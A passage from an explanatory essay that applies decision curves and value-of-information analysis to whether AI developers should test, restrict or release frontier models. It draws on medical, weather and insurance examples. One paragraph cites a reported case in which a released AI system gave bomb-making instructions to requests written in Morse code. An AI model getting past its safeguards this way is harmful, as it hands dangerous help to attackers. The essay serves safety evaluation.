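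The developer can estimate the counts by having people review a sample of the requests the filter blocked and a sample of those it let through. It could also train the filter to maximise net benefit. Chi and Birbil (2026) do this for risk scores in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, using data that include records of whether 150,000 borrowers fell seriously behind on their debts.

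Some assumptions are still doubtful for filters. The formula gives every true positive the same value, though some harmful requests are far more dangerous than others. Flores and colleagues assume that the share of positive cases is the same in testing and in use, but attackers who learn what a filter blocks will change their requests. They also distinguish independent decisions from decisions that share a fixed budget. If a developer's staff can investigate only 50 suspicious accounts a day, flagging one more account means dropping another. The developer then needs to know how many of the 50 most suspicious accounts are true positives, which the ordinary decision curve doesn't show.

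### Single releases

The method is much less suited to the release of a frontier model. A decision curve requires a set of cases in which the researcher knows both the prediction and the outcome, as Vickers and colleagues (2008) note. The release of a new model is a single case, and the developer may never learn the outcome. If it withholds the model, it can't observe what would have happened. If it releases the model and no attack follows, the model may have been safe, or it may have been able to help an attacker but none tried to use it.

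The same paper gives a way to calculate net benefit from predicted probabilities when outcomes are missing. The 1,000 imagined releases similarly rely on assumed probabilities. They express the assumed prior, sensitivity and specificity as whole numbers, and add no evidence that those figures are right. A small error in the figures can change the result. If the test caught 84% of dangerous models instead of 90%, it would miss 8 of the 50, and following it would be worse than withholding everything.

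The net benefit of using a model also depends on its calibration. Chi and Birbil cite a proof that if predicted risks match observed frequencies at every level of risk, decisions based on them have at least as high a net benefit as treating everyone or no one. They also warn that a model that is well calibrated on average can still lead to poor decisions if its estimates are imprecise near the threshold.

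The estimates that matter most to the developer in the example are those close to 1%, and it has no direct way to check them. Suppose it released 100 models, each with an estimated risk of 1%, and learned for certain that none was dangerous. The chance of that result is 37% if the true risk for each model is 1%, 13% if it is 2%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. Even 100 known outcomes would therefore be weak evidence about whether the risk was above or below the threshold, and no developer has nearly that many comparable releases.

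Net benefit is still useful for a single release, for working out what a set of assumptions implies. In the example, it shows that the case for relying on the test depends on how many dangerous models the test misses. A developer would need good evidence about that number to defend using the test.

### Disagreement about the threshold

Vickers and colleagues (2016) argue that researchers need only a range of reasonable thresholds to use net benefit, and that practical considerations can supply one. They are answering critics who object that the exchange rate between misses and false alarms is subjective. In their example, a urologist rejects thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. A model that has the highest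 net benefit throughout this range is the right choice whatever the patient's exact preference. And if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, a model that predicts such risks can't help with the decision.

This reply works less well for dangerous AI models, because the range of defensible thresholds is much wider. The urologist's limits differ by a factor of four, while the thresholds of the three board members in the earlier example differ by a factor of 100. A test would need to be extremely accurate to have the highest net benefit across that range. The decision curve can still show who should accept the test as a basis for the decision.

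### Rival summaries

When one test is better at low thresholds and another at high ones, a single score can combine the results across thresholds. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) applies the Brier score to two tests for a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure if found early. One patient in five has the disease. The first test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the second has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Doctors should prefer the first test, which has a net benefit of 0.169 at a threshold of 5%, compared with 0.098 for the second. But the first test has a Brier score of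 0.41 and the second 0.14, where lower is better. Even assuming that nobody is ill scores better than the first test, at 0.20.

Flores and colleagues explain that this happens because the Brier score equals the average loss from a model's errors over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if an unnecessary treatment is worse than a missed disease. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism, but they propose averaging over a plausible range of thresholds instead of abandoning averages.

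The researchers tested this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug starting at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned to a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three), but it had the best score when only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted.

For catastrophic risks, the choice of average matters as much as the range. If a developer averaged evenly over thresholds from 0.1% to 10%, about 91% of the weight would fall on thresholds above 1%, and the most cautious people would hardly count. Flores and colleagues also offer a version based on the log loss, another common score, which spreads the weight evenly over the log odds, so about half would fall on each side of 1%.

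*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with Brier curves, which plot the loss from a model's errors at each threshold. Millard and colleagues prove that the two methods always rank the same model higher at any single threshold, so the dispute is only about how to compare or combine results across thresholds. They find that each method does this with an assumption that may be false. Net benefit holds the loss from a miss constant across thresholds and lets the loss from a false alarm vary, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two losses constant.

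The board members disagree about the loss from a dangerous release, so a true positive is worth 90 to the member with the 10% threshold and 990 to the member with the 1% threshold. In payoff units, the test improves on the best alternative by 2.15 for the first member and 2.65 for the second, so it is worth slightly more to the second. The gain in net benefit is still about nine times as large for the first member (0.0239 compared with 0.0027), because net benefit divides each member's payoff by the value that member places on a true positive.

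For the same reason, the area under a decision curve is a doubtful summary. Piovani, Sokou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, describe it as a measure of a model's overall usefulness, while Millard and colleagues say it has no meaningful interpretation. It is safer to compare strategies one threshold at a time, and to combine results across thresholds only after stating how harmful each kind of error is at each threshold.

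### Statistical significance

Researchers also disagree about whether a difference in net benefit should be statistically significant before anyone acts on it. Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue that it need not be. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Past data suggest that one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to take one of the two.

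Requiring statistical significance would also rule out many useful models. In a simulated study of 600 patients, a model for deciding on biopsies had a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to 9 fewer biopsies per 100 patients, but it was not quite significant. A study would need about 12,000 patients to have a reasonable chance of showing a significant difference at a threshold of 7.5%, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few.

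Other statisticians want researchers to report the uncertainty. Kerr and co-authors argue, in an editorial that Vickers and colleagues discuss, that policy makers need some measure of it, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers acknowledged in 2008 that doctors might reasonably want to be confident that a model wouldn't make outcomes worse before they gave up an established practice.

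A significance requirement would be impossible to meet for AI releases, since even the 5% threshold would require more cases than anyone will ever have. Requiring significance before relying on an all-clear could also count the need for caution twice, because the developer's payoffs already treat a dangerous release as 99 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe model.

But the comparison with the bus is weaker for a developer than for a doctor, because the statistician has to leave now, while a developer can often delay a release and run more tests. Vickers and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the option with the highest expected payoff for now, and asking separately whether further research would be worth doing.

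## The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing a result, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. In the party example, the host expects 70 from the garden without a forecast. The better forecast predicts rain on 38 Saturdays in 100, and the host would rent the hall on those days. The host would use the garden on the other 62, and 56 of those are dry. The average payoff is then 78.8, so the forecast is worth 8.8 and the host should not pay 10 for it.

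A developer can use the same measure to decide whether to run more tests before a release.

### Perfect and imperfect information

*Applied statistical decision theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out two measures of the value of information. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gain from learning the true state for certain. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the gain from a particular test or sample, allowing for its errors. EVSI can never be higher than EVPI, because no test can be more useful than knowing the true state.

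In the running example, releasing a safe model is worth 10 units and releasing a dangerous one −990, so a developer with a 5% prior that its model is dangerous would withhold it. If the developer could learn the truth, it would release the 95% of such models that are safe, for an average gain of 9.5 units per model. This gain is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The expected value of sample information (EVSI) for the earlier test is its gain of 2.65 units per model, or 28% of the EVPI.

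| Prior risk | Best choice now | Expected payoff now | EVPI | EVSI of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 9 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1% | Either | 0 | 9.9 | 6.93 |
| 5% | Withhold | 0 | 9.5 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |

The EVSI is exactly zero at priors of 0.1% and 10%, although the test moves the developer's estimate in both cases. The two developers should react differently, however, because their values in the EVPI column differ. At 10%, the developer gives up a lot by withholding models that are mostly safe, so a better test could be worth as much as 9 units. At 0.1%, the developer already gets nearly all the available benefit by releasing, so even a perfect test would add less than 1 unit.

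Perfect information is only a benchmark. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is still a useful quick check, because a developer can calculate it without knowing anything about the test. If the EVPI is lower than the cost of testing, no test is worth running.

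### The cost of testing and delay

Suppose that the test costs 0.5 units to run and delays the release enough to reduce the benefit of a safe model from 10 units to 9. At a prior of 5%, the developer would release 760 safe models and 5 dangerous ones out of 1,000. The delay reduces the average gain from 2.65 units to 1.89, and the cost of the test reduces it further to 1.39. Testing is still worthwhile, but its value is about half what it was.

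At a prior of 10%, the developer would withhold the model whatever the result, so it loses nothing from the delay and wastes only the 0.5 units spent on testing. At 0.1%, testing delays a release that would have gone ahead without the test, so the developer loses about 1 unit from the delay as well as the 0.5 for the test. The total of 1.5 exceeds the EVPI of 0.99, so the developer shouldn't run even a perfect test on those terms.

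### When information has any value at all

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves that information has a positive value if and only if there is some chance that the posterior will fall outside the *confidence set*. This is the set of posteriors at which the option that was best beforehand is still best.

Their example has two possible states and three options worth considering:

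| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Best when the probability of state 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | Below 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Between 1/3 and 4/5 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | Above 4/5 |

At a prior of 1/2, option B is the best choice and the confidence set runs from 1/3 to 4/5. A test that would move the probability of state 2 to either 40% or 60% has no value, because B is best in both cases. A stronger test that would move it to either 25% or 75%, with equal chances, has value because 25% is outside the set, even though B is still best at 75%. At 25%, option A has an expected payoff of 2.25, compared with 2 for B. The decision-maker gains 0.25 half of the time, so the test is worth 0.125.

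To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that every possible posterior is inside the set. The decision-maker can then keep the original choice and do just as well without looking at the result. If some posterior is outside the set, the decision-maker can switch to a better choice in that case and keep the original choice in all others, which raises the average payoff.

For the developer with a prior of 5%, the confidence set is every risk from 1% to 100%, because withholding is best throughout that range. An all-clear lowers the risk to 0.65%, which is outside the set. At a prior of 10% the set is the same, but an all-clear lowers the risk only to 1.37%, which is still in the set, so withholding remains best.

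The argument for fine-grained options began with the premise that an evaluation is useful only if some result would change the response. The theorem shows that this is true for a single decision-maker who has fixed options and payoffs and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The converse is also true, so any evaluation that could change the best response has some value before subtracting its cost. But the theorem doesn't support the argument's other premises, because it applies equally to a developer with two options and one with twenty.

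A real developer may not meet those conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override accurate results. If a company will release a model whatever its testers find, the tests have no value for that decision, even if a calculation based on the company's official priorities gives a high EVSI.

De Lara and Gossner also show how much a small amount of information is worth. They consider an owner deciding whether to insure a valuable possession, and for how much. The owner's best choice is to buy no insurance below a certain risk of loss, and to buy more cover as the risk rises above it. The owner then learns that the risk is slightly higher or slightly lower than expected.

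This news is worthless to an owner well below the threshold. For an owner exactly at the threshold, its value is proportional to the size of the change in risk. An owner above the threshold can use the news to adjust the amount of cover, but its value is proportional only to the square of the change, so news of a change half as large is worth a quarter as much. The gain is small because the old amount of cover was already close to the new best amount.

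The contrast between the first two cases also applies to the AI developer. If its prior is exactly 1%, it gains 0.5 units on average from learning whether the risk is 0.9% or 1.1%, when both are equally likely. If its prior is 5%, it gains nothing from learning whether the risk is 4.9% or 5.1%.

### Clinical prediction models

Medical researchers use these measures to decide whether a prediction model needs more study. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021), Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson extended EVPI to models built from limited data. They used data from 1,000 patients to build a model of the risk of death after a heart attack. At a threshold of 2%, using the model raised net benefit by 0.0006 over the best strategy without a model. A model with the correct risks would have raised net benefit by 0.0011, so the EVPI was the difference, 0.0005.

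Researchers also need to test, or *validate*, an existing model on new patients before doctors adopt it. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked out what a further validation study would be worth. They built a similar model from 17,796 patients outside the US and supposed they had only 500 American patients to test it on. At the 2% threshold, the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for giving everyone more aggressive treatment.

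With only 500 patients, the model's advantage of 0.0020 might have been luck. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from these patients to represent what might be true of the whole population. The model was the best strategy in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone was best in the rest. In one sample, treating everyone was better by 0.0074. Averaging such gains over all 10,000 samples, and counting zero whenever the model was best, gives an EVPI of 0.0005.

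That is a small gain per patient, but the US has about 800,000 heart attacks a year. Across all of them, the gain is equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more patients who would otherwise die, or sparing 19,600 patients an unnecessary treatment. The researchers concluded that collecting more data seemed justified, since validation studies often reuse existing records and are fairly cheap.

The 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so the result was not statistically significant. Doctors should still use the model for now. Whether more research is worth doing is a separate question, which the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) helps answer.

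*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) added EVSI, which helps determine how large the next study should be. At the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 more patients would be worth 0.00101 per decision, or 806 true positives a year, compared with 0.00125, or 1,004 true positives, for perfect information (the EVPI). Increasing the study beyond 4,000 patients would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero, so a study of any size would have had no value for the decision.

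The EVPI at the 2% threshold is more than twice the 2022 figure, although both come from the same number of patients and deaths. The later calculation added a flat prior, which treats every level of sensitivity and specificity as equally likely before any data are seen. In a calculation from the published counts, this prior reduces the model's expected advantage from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. Information is worth more when two options are this close. The choice of prior could matter even more for AI models, where data are much scarcer.

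An AI developer can estimate the value of validating its own test. Suppose the developer with a 5% prior thinks the test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 84% or 96%. Following the test gains 5.62 units per model if the sensitivity is 96% and loses 0.32 if it is 84%. Learning the true figure would let the developer ignore the test if the sensitivity is 84%. This would avoid the 0.32 loss half the time, so it is worth 0.16 units per model on average. If the sensitivity were equally likely to be 80% or 100%, following the test would lose 2.3 units at 80%, and learning the true figure would be worth 1.15.

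Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that the best sample size maximizes the study's value minus its cost. This is hard to calculate in medicine because net benefit is measured in patients, while research budgets are in money. The developer in the example can compare the two directly only because the example assumes that money, public benefits and deaths can all be measured on one scale.

### Weather forecasts and the users who need them

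A forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to another. Richardson explains this in *Predictability and economic value* with the *cost-loss model*. A user can pay a cost C to protect against bad weather, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if it comes. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is above the user's threshold, which is the cost-loss ratio C/L.

Richardson measures a forecast's value as a share of what a perfect forecast would be worth, which is EVSI divided by EVPI. This share is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the *base rate*, or how often the bad weather occurs. Without a forecast, these users have no reason to prefer protecting to doing nothing, so even weak evidence can settle the choice. For them, the share equals the forecast's hit rate minus its false alarm rate.

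The test for dangerous models follows the same rule. At a prior of 1%, which equals the developer's threshold, the test provides 6.93 of a possible 9.9 units. This 70% share equals the test's hit rate of 90% minus its false alarm rate of 20%. A developer or outside evaluator with a limited testing budget should therefore prioritize models whose estimated risk is close to the threshold, if the stakes and test quality are similar.

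Richardson gives the example of a yes-or-no forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. Many real users have low ratios, such as 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards. Forecasts that gave a probability of rain helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

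Severe events are harder to forecast usefully because they are rare. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that acting on a system's warnings leads to a lower average loss than never acting only if the system's hit rate is high enough relative to its false alarm rate. The required ratio rises as the event becomes rarer. For the developer with a prior of 0.1%, the hit rate would have to be about 10 times the false alarm rate, but the test's hit rate is only 4.5 times its false alarm rate.

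Stephenson also finds that the best warning policy depends on whether the user wants to reduce average losses or extreme ones. In an example where a damaging frost occurs on about one day in 30, a false alarm rate of 8% minimises the average monthly loss, while a rate of 23% best limits the loss in an unusually bad month. A developer that is especially averse to catastrophe might likewise have reason to accept more false alarms than the calculations here suggest, but only if its figure for the loss from a dangerous release doesn't already include that aversion.

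### Learning about capability or safeguards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses that capability is only part of risk. A model released with safeguards is dangerous only if it can help attackers and they can get past the safeguards. A developer with limited time may have to choose which of these two conditions to study. *Partial perfect information* means learning the truth about one unknown while the others stay uncertain. Estimating its value for each condition helps the developer choose.

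In 1966, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed that learning one unknown can be worth much more than learning another. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing the rivals' lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Knowing that bid lets the company control whether it wins, because it can bid slightly lower.

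Suppose the AI developer can release a model with a fixed set of safeguards or withhold it. The payoffs are the same as before. The developer thinks the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards are independent. The table shows three models, each with a 5% overall risk.

| Chance the model is capable | Chance the safeguards fail | Value of learning about capability | Value of learning about safeguards | Value of learning both |
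|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In the top row, the developer has a 90% chance of learning that the model isn't capable, and it could then release the model for a gain of 10 units. Learning whether the model is capable is therefore worth 9 units. The developer has only a 50% chance of learning that the safeguards work, so that information is worth 5 units. Either finding alone would justify a release, so the developer should investigate the question more likely to have a favorable answer.

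As models improve, the developer is likely to move down the table. Once it is sure that a model is capable, further capability tests have no value for this decision, so it should focus on testing the safeguards. Anthropic was closer to the middle row with Claude Mythos Preview, at least on capability, because the company found it hard to be confident either way.

These figures assume perfect information, and real tests can change the comparison. In the middle row, for example, the developer might have one test for each unknown, both with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An all-clear on capability would lower the chance that the model is capable from 50% to 11%, and the overall risk to 1.1%. That is still slightly too high for a release, so the capability test has an EVSI of zero. An all-clear on safeguards would lower the overall risk to 0.7%, and that test has an EVSI of 2.3.

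The capability test is still useful when combined with the safeguard test, so a developer that judged each test separately would wrongly discard it. If the developer runs both and releases only after two all-clears, it gains 2.79 units on average, 0.49 more than with the safeguard test alone. The capability test adds this value because an alarm on it would raise the estimated overall risk back above 1%, even after an all-clear on safeguards.

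To get these benefits, evaluators must be able to tell the two unknowns apart. A model that fails to answer dangerous questions may lack the knowledge, or it may be following instructions to refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers could help outside evaluators distinguish these cases by sharing details of how they set up the model. An evaluator who mistakes a refusal for inability will underestimate the harm that could follow if the safeguards fail.

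Safeguards are also hard to test thoroughly because attackers can try approaches that testers haven't thought of. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of an AI system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Perfect information about safeguards may be worth 9 units in the middle row, but a developer can't get it, so it should compare the tests it could run.

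## How adding response options changes the value of an evaluation

In the calculations so far, the developer could either release the model openly or withhold it. Adding an option in between can't make the developer worse off, because the developer can always ignore it. But the new option can make a useless test worth running, or take away most of the value of a useful one.

### Strength, target and timing

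A set of response options is more fine-grained when more of them are best at some level of risk. With only two possible states, each of these options is best over one continuous range of risk, so with three such options, the best choice switches at two points.

Developers can create finer options in three ways. They can vary the strength of their safeguards, for example by making a misuse filter stricter. They can target their restrictions, by giving access only to certain users or blocking only certain topics. And they can change the timing of a release, by delaying it or carrying it out in stages.

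Some intermediate options add nothing. Suppose the developer releases its model to a random 10% of users, and this cuts the benefit and the harm by the same factor. The release is then worth +1 if the model is safe and −99 if it is dangerous. Its expected value is 1 − 100p, exactly a tenth of the 10 − 1,000p for a full release. Below a 1% risk, both values are positive and the full release is worth ten times as much, while above 1% both are negative and withholding is better. The 10% release is never strictly the best choice, so the developer still has only two useful options, full release and withholding.

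A middle option matters only if it cuts harm by a larger factor than benefit. The developer might choose the 10% of users by vetting them instead of at random. If the vetted users account for 30% of the benefit and 1% of the harm, a release to them is worth +3 or −9.9. This is the best choice for any risk between 0.7% and 23%, although the number of users is the same as with random selection.

A random 10% release can also be worthwhile if the developer learns something from it. Suppose the trial always reveals whether the model is dangerous, and waiting for the result reduces the benefit by 1 unit. A safe model then yields 9 units, and a dangerous one causes a loss of 99 units before the developer withdraws it. This staged release is the best choice when the probability that the model is dangerous is between 0.11% and 8.3%. If the trial exposes only half of the dangerous models, the range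 shrinks to 0.22–1.6%. If it exposes none of them, the trial only adds a delay.

*Decision Flexibility* (2013) makes the same point about any choice that someone can revise later. Being able to revise adds value only if revising after the information arrives has a better expected result than committing to one alternative at the start.

All this assumes a single decision-maker who maximises expected value. Partial releases can also help when several people each have a veto. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider AI deployments that go ahead only if they meet every stakeholder's minimum standard. In one example, each of three options is unacceptable to one of three stakeholders, but all three stakeholders accept a mixture that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time.

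The 10% release could play this role in the running example. A commercial team might insist on at least 1 unit of benefit if the model is safe, while a safety team might refuse to risk losing more than 100 units if it is dangerous. Only the 10% release would satisfy both. When no mixture is acceptable to everyone, Choo and colleagues recommend that developers look for new options, such as extra safeguards, instead of searching longer for a compromise among the old ones.

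### Adding a guarded release

Suppose the developer can also release the model with a misuse filter that stops most harmful requests and some legitimate ones. This guarded release is worth +7 if the model is safe and −93 if it is dangerous. It keeps 70% of the benefit of an open release but only about 9% of the harm.

The expected value of a guarded release is 7 − 100p. It is better than an open release when the risk is above 0.33% and better than withholding when the risk is below 7%. The table shows how adding this option changes the value of the earlier test, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

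| Prior risk | Payoff without the test, two options | EVSI, two options | Payoff without the test, three options | EVSI, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0 | 6.93 | 6 | 1.48 |
| 5% | 0 | 2.65 | 2 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.11 |

Adding a third option makes the test useful at priors of 0.1% and 10%, where it was useless with two. At 0.1%, an alarm raises the risk to 0.45%, which is high enough to justify the filter but not withholding the model. At 10%, an all-clear lowers the risk to 1.37%, which is low enough to release the model with the filter but not without it. These two rows support the claim that evaluations need fine-grained options.

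At a prior of 1%, however, the guarded release reduces the value of the test by almost 80%. If the developer can only release or withhold, both options are worth 0 at this risk, so any expected gain has to come from testing. Adding the guarded release lets the developer expect 6 units without testing. An alarm raises the risk to 4.35%, where the guarded release is still best, so only an all-clear can change the developer's decision.

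At 5%, adding a third option hardly changes the value of the test, but it changes how the developer uses the result. If the developer can only release or withhold the model, it plans to withhold it and switches to release after an all-clear. When a guarded release is also possible, the developer plans on that and withholds the model only if the test raises an alarm.

In every row, the developer's total expected payoff with the test is higher when it has three options. At a prior of 1%, the total rises from 6.93 to 7.48, even though the test contributes much less of it. Gaining an option can never lower the total, because the developer can still respond to each result as it did before.

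A compromise like this can never raise the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), though. A developer that knew the truth would release a safe model openly and withhold a dangerous one, so it would never use the guarded release. Its payoff with perfect information therefore stays the same, while its payoff without information may rise. The EVPI falls from 9.9 to 3.9 at a prior of 1% and from 9.5 to 7.5 at 5%, and it doesn't change at the other two priors. Compromises are useful because real tests leave developers uncertain.

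### How a compromise divides the stakes

This pattern arises because each switching point has its own stakes. When a developer switches from an open release to withholding, it avoids a loss of 990 units if the model is dangerous and gives up 10 units if the model is safe. The stakes at that switching point are the sum of these two amounts, 1,000 units.

Adding the option of a guarded release replaces the switching point at 1% with two others. At 0.33%, moving from an open to a guarded release avoids a loss of 897 and gives up 3, so the stakes there are 900. At 7%, moving from a guarded release to withholding avoids a loss of 93 and gives up 7, so the stakes there are 100. The original stakes of 1,000 are now divided between the two new switching points.

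The EVSI of any test can be calculated from these figures as a sum over all switching points. Each switching point contributes the average distance by which the test's results move the estimated risk past that point, multiplied by the stakes. The average includes all results, and those that don't move the estimate past the point count as zero.

At a prior of 10%, for instance, 73% of tests give an all-clear, which lowers the risk to 1.37%. That is 5.63 percentage points below the switching point at 7%, so that point contributes 0.73 × 0.0563 × 100 = 4.11. The switching point at 0.33% contributes nothing because the all-clear doesn't lower the risk that far. With only two options, the single switching point was at 1%, and the all-clear left the risk just above it.

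A compromise therefore makes the test more valuable to a developer if it shifts enough of the stakes to decisions that the results could change, and less valuable if it shifts them away from such decisions.

### A nearly perfect safeguard

The second effect is strongest when a safeguard works very well. Suppose releasing the model with a new filter is worth +9.9 if the model is safe and −1 if it is dangerous. Releasing with the filter is then the best choice whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 0.01% and 91%.

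The test is now worthless at all four priors because no result would change the developer's decision. The estimated risk after a test ranges from 0.0125% (an all-clear at a prior of 0.1%) to 33% (an alarm at a prior of 10%). The developer should release the model with the filter at any risk between 0.01% and 91%. Almost all of the stakes have moved to the lower of these two thresholds, and the remaining 11 units are at the upper one.

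The developer is still best off in this situation. Without running any test, it can expect 9.89, 9.79, 9.36 and 8.81 units at the four priors, all higher than what it could get with the weaker filter and the test combined. The value of information can be low because the developer's options are too crude to make use of the evidence, or because one option is so good that the evidence hardly matters.

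The result applies only to tests of whether the model is dangerous. The developer would still need good evidence that the filter cuts the loss from 990 units to 1, and might well use the money it saved to test the filter.

### Options that make all information more valuable

Adding the guarded release raises the value of the test at some priors and lowers it at others. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) examines which new options never lower the value of any information, whatever the decision-maker's prior.

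His example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a fracture in which the bone has moved out of place. At first, the doctor can either do nothing, which is best for a sprain, or put the hand in a cast, which is best for both kinds of fracture. An insurer then considers paying for one more treatment.

One possible new treatment is surgery, which is risky and worthwhile only if the doctor is confident that the bone has moved. Surgery would replace the cast in some cases, but the doctor would still do nothing in the same cases as before. The other is a course of stretching exercises, which are better than nothing for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain. They are the best choice when the doctor is unsure whether the hand is broken, so they would replace the cast in some cases and doing nothing in others.

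Whitmeyer calls a new option *refining* if it is sometimes the best choice and takes over part of the range of only one existing option. Surgery is refining, but the exercises are not. He proves that adding one useful option raises or preserves the value of all information if and only if the option is refining.

The exercises show how an option can fail this condition. Suppose a sprain and a fracture are equally likely, and the doctor considers doing nothing and using a cast equally good. Any relevant information, however weak, would help the doctor choose between them. Once the exercises are available, they are the best choice for this patient, and weak information has no value because the doctor would still choose them after learning it.

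The theorem depends on comparing how much a new option improves the decision-maker's expected payoff before and after a test. This improvement varies with the level of risk and may be zero. The option raises the test's value only if the average improvement after seeing the result is larger than the improvement beforehand. For the guarded release at a prior of 1%, the improvement is 6 units before the test. Afterwards, it is 2.65 units if there is an alarm, which happens 20.7% of the time, and zero if there is an all-clear. The average is 0.55 units, so adding this option lowers the EVSI by 5.45, from 6.93 to 1.48.

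#### Compromises and countermeasures

When there are only two states, a compromise between releasing and withholding is never refining. By definition, it is worse than an open release if the model is certainly safe, and worse than withholding if the model is certainly dangerous. Expected payoffs change linearly with the risk, so the compromise has its largest advantage over the old options at the old switching point. If it is ever the best choice, it is best there and for some distance on both sides, so it takes over part of both options' ranges.

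Adding a third state, such as a moderately dangerous model, wouldn't make the guarded release refining, because a developer might still be almost certain that the model was either safe or severely dangerous. The guarded release would then take over part of both ranges, as before.

An option is refining only if it is the best choice when some state is certain. For example, the developer could withhold the model and also pay for defences against the attacks it makes possible, such as fixes for vulnerable software. These defences would be valuable if the model is dangerous, because other developers may soon have similar models. Suppose this active countermeasure is worth −1 if the model is safe and +50 if it is dangerous. It is better than withholding alone when the risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. It therefore replaces withholding as the best choice above that level, but doesn't change the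 switching point at 1%.

| Prior risk | EVSI, release or withhold | EVSI, with a guarded release | EVSI, with a nearly perfect safeguard | EVSI, with a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 6.93 | 1.48 | 0 | 7.18 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 2.86 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 10% | 0 | 4.11 | 0 | 0.22 |

Each of the last three columns adds one option to releasing and withholding. The countermeasure is the only one that never lowers the value of the test, because it adds 51 units of new stakes at a risk of 2% without moving the existing ones. But it raises that value only slightly. At a prior of 10%, the guarded release makes the test about 19 times as valuable as the countermeasure does. A developer that knows its prior and its test may reasonably prefer an option that fails Whitmeyer's condition.

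Some countermeasures are not refining. If the defences reduced value by only 0.4 units when the model is safe, the countermeasure would be worth slightly more than either of the other two options at a risk of 1%. It would also replace some open releases, and information that moved the risk only slightly above or below 1% would lose some of its value.

#### Adding or removing several options

If each new option is refining by itself, adding them all together also raises the value of all information. Whitmeyer finds cases where options that aren't refining by themselves do this together, but these cases require an exact match between the payoffs, and a small change in the payoffs removes the effect.

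He also shows that new options can add switching points while making information less valuable. This happens when the new options differ less in payoff than the ones they replace. A party host with several excellent venues, each slightly better in different weather, might switch after every forecast but gain little.

Removing options doesn't reliably make information more valuable either. Whitmeyer proves that removing options can't raise the value of all information unless the removal changes nothing or leaves only options that were never the best choice before. For example, a regulator might ban guarded releases, hoping that developers will take their test results more seriously. The value of the test would rise from 1.48 to 6.93 for a developer with a prior of 1%, but it would fall from 4.11 to zero for one with a prior of 10%.

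New options can change how much a developer chooses to test. If the test costs 2 units, a developer with a prior of 1% would run it when the only options are to release or withhold, but not when guarded release is also available. A developer with a prior of 10% would run it only when guarded release is available. Whitmeyer proves that, with two states and a standard family of costs, a new option that is sometimes best leads to at least as much testing at every prior if and only if it is refining.

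### Separate decisions

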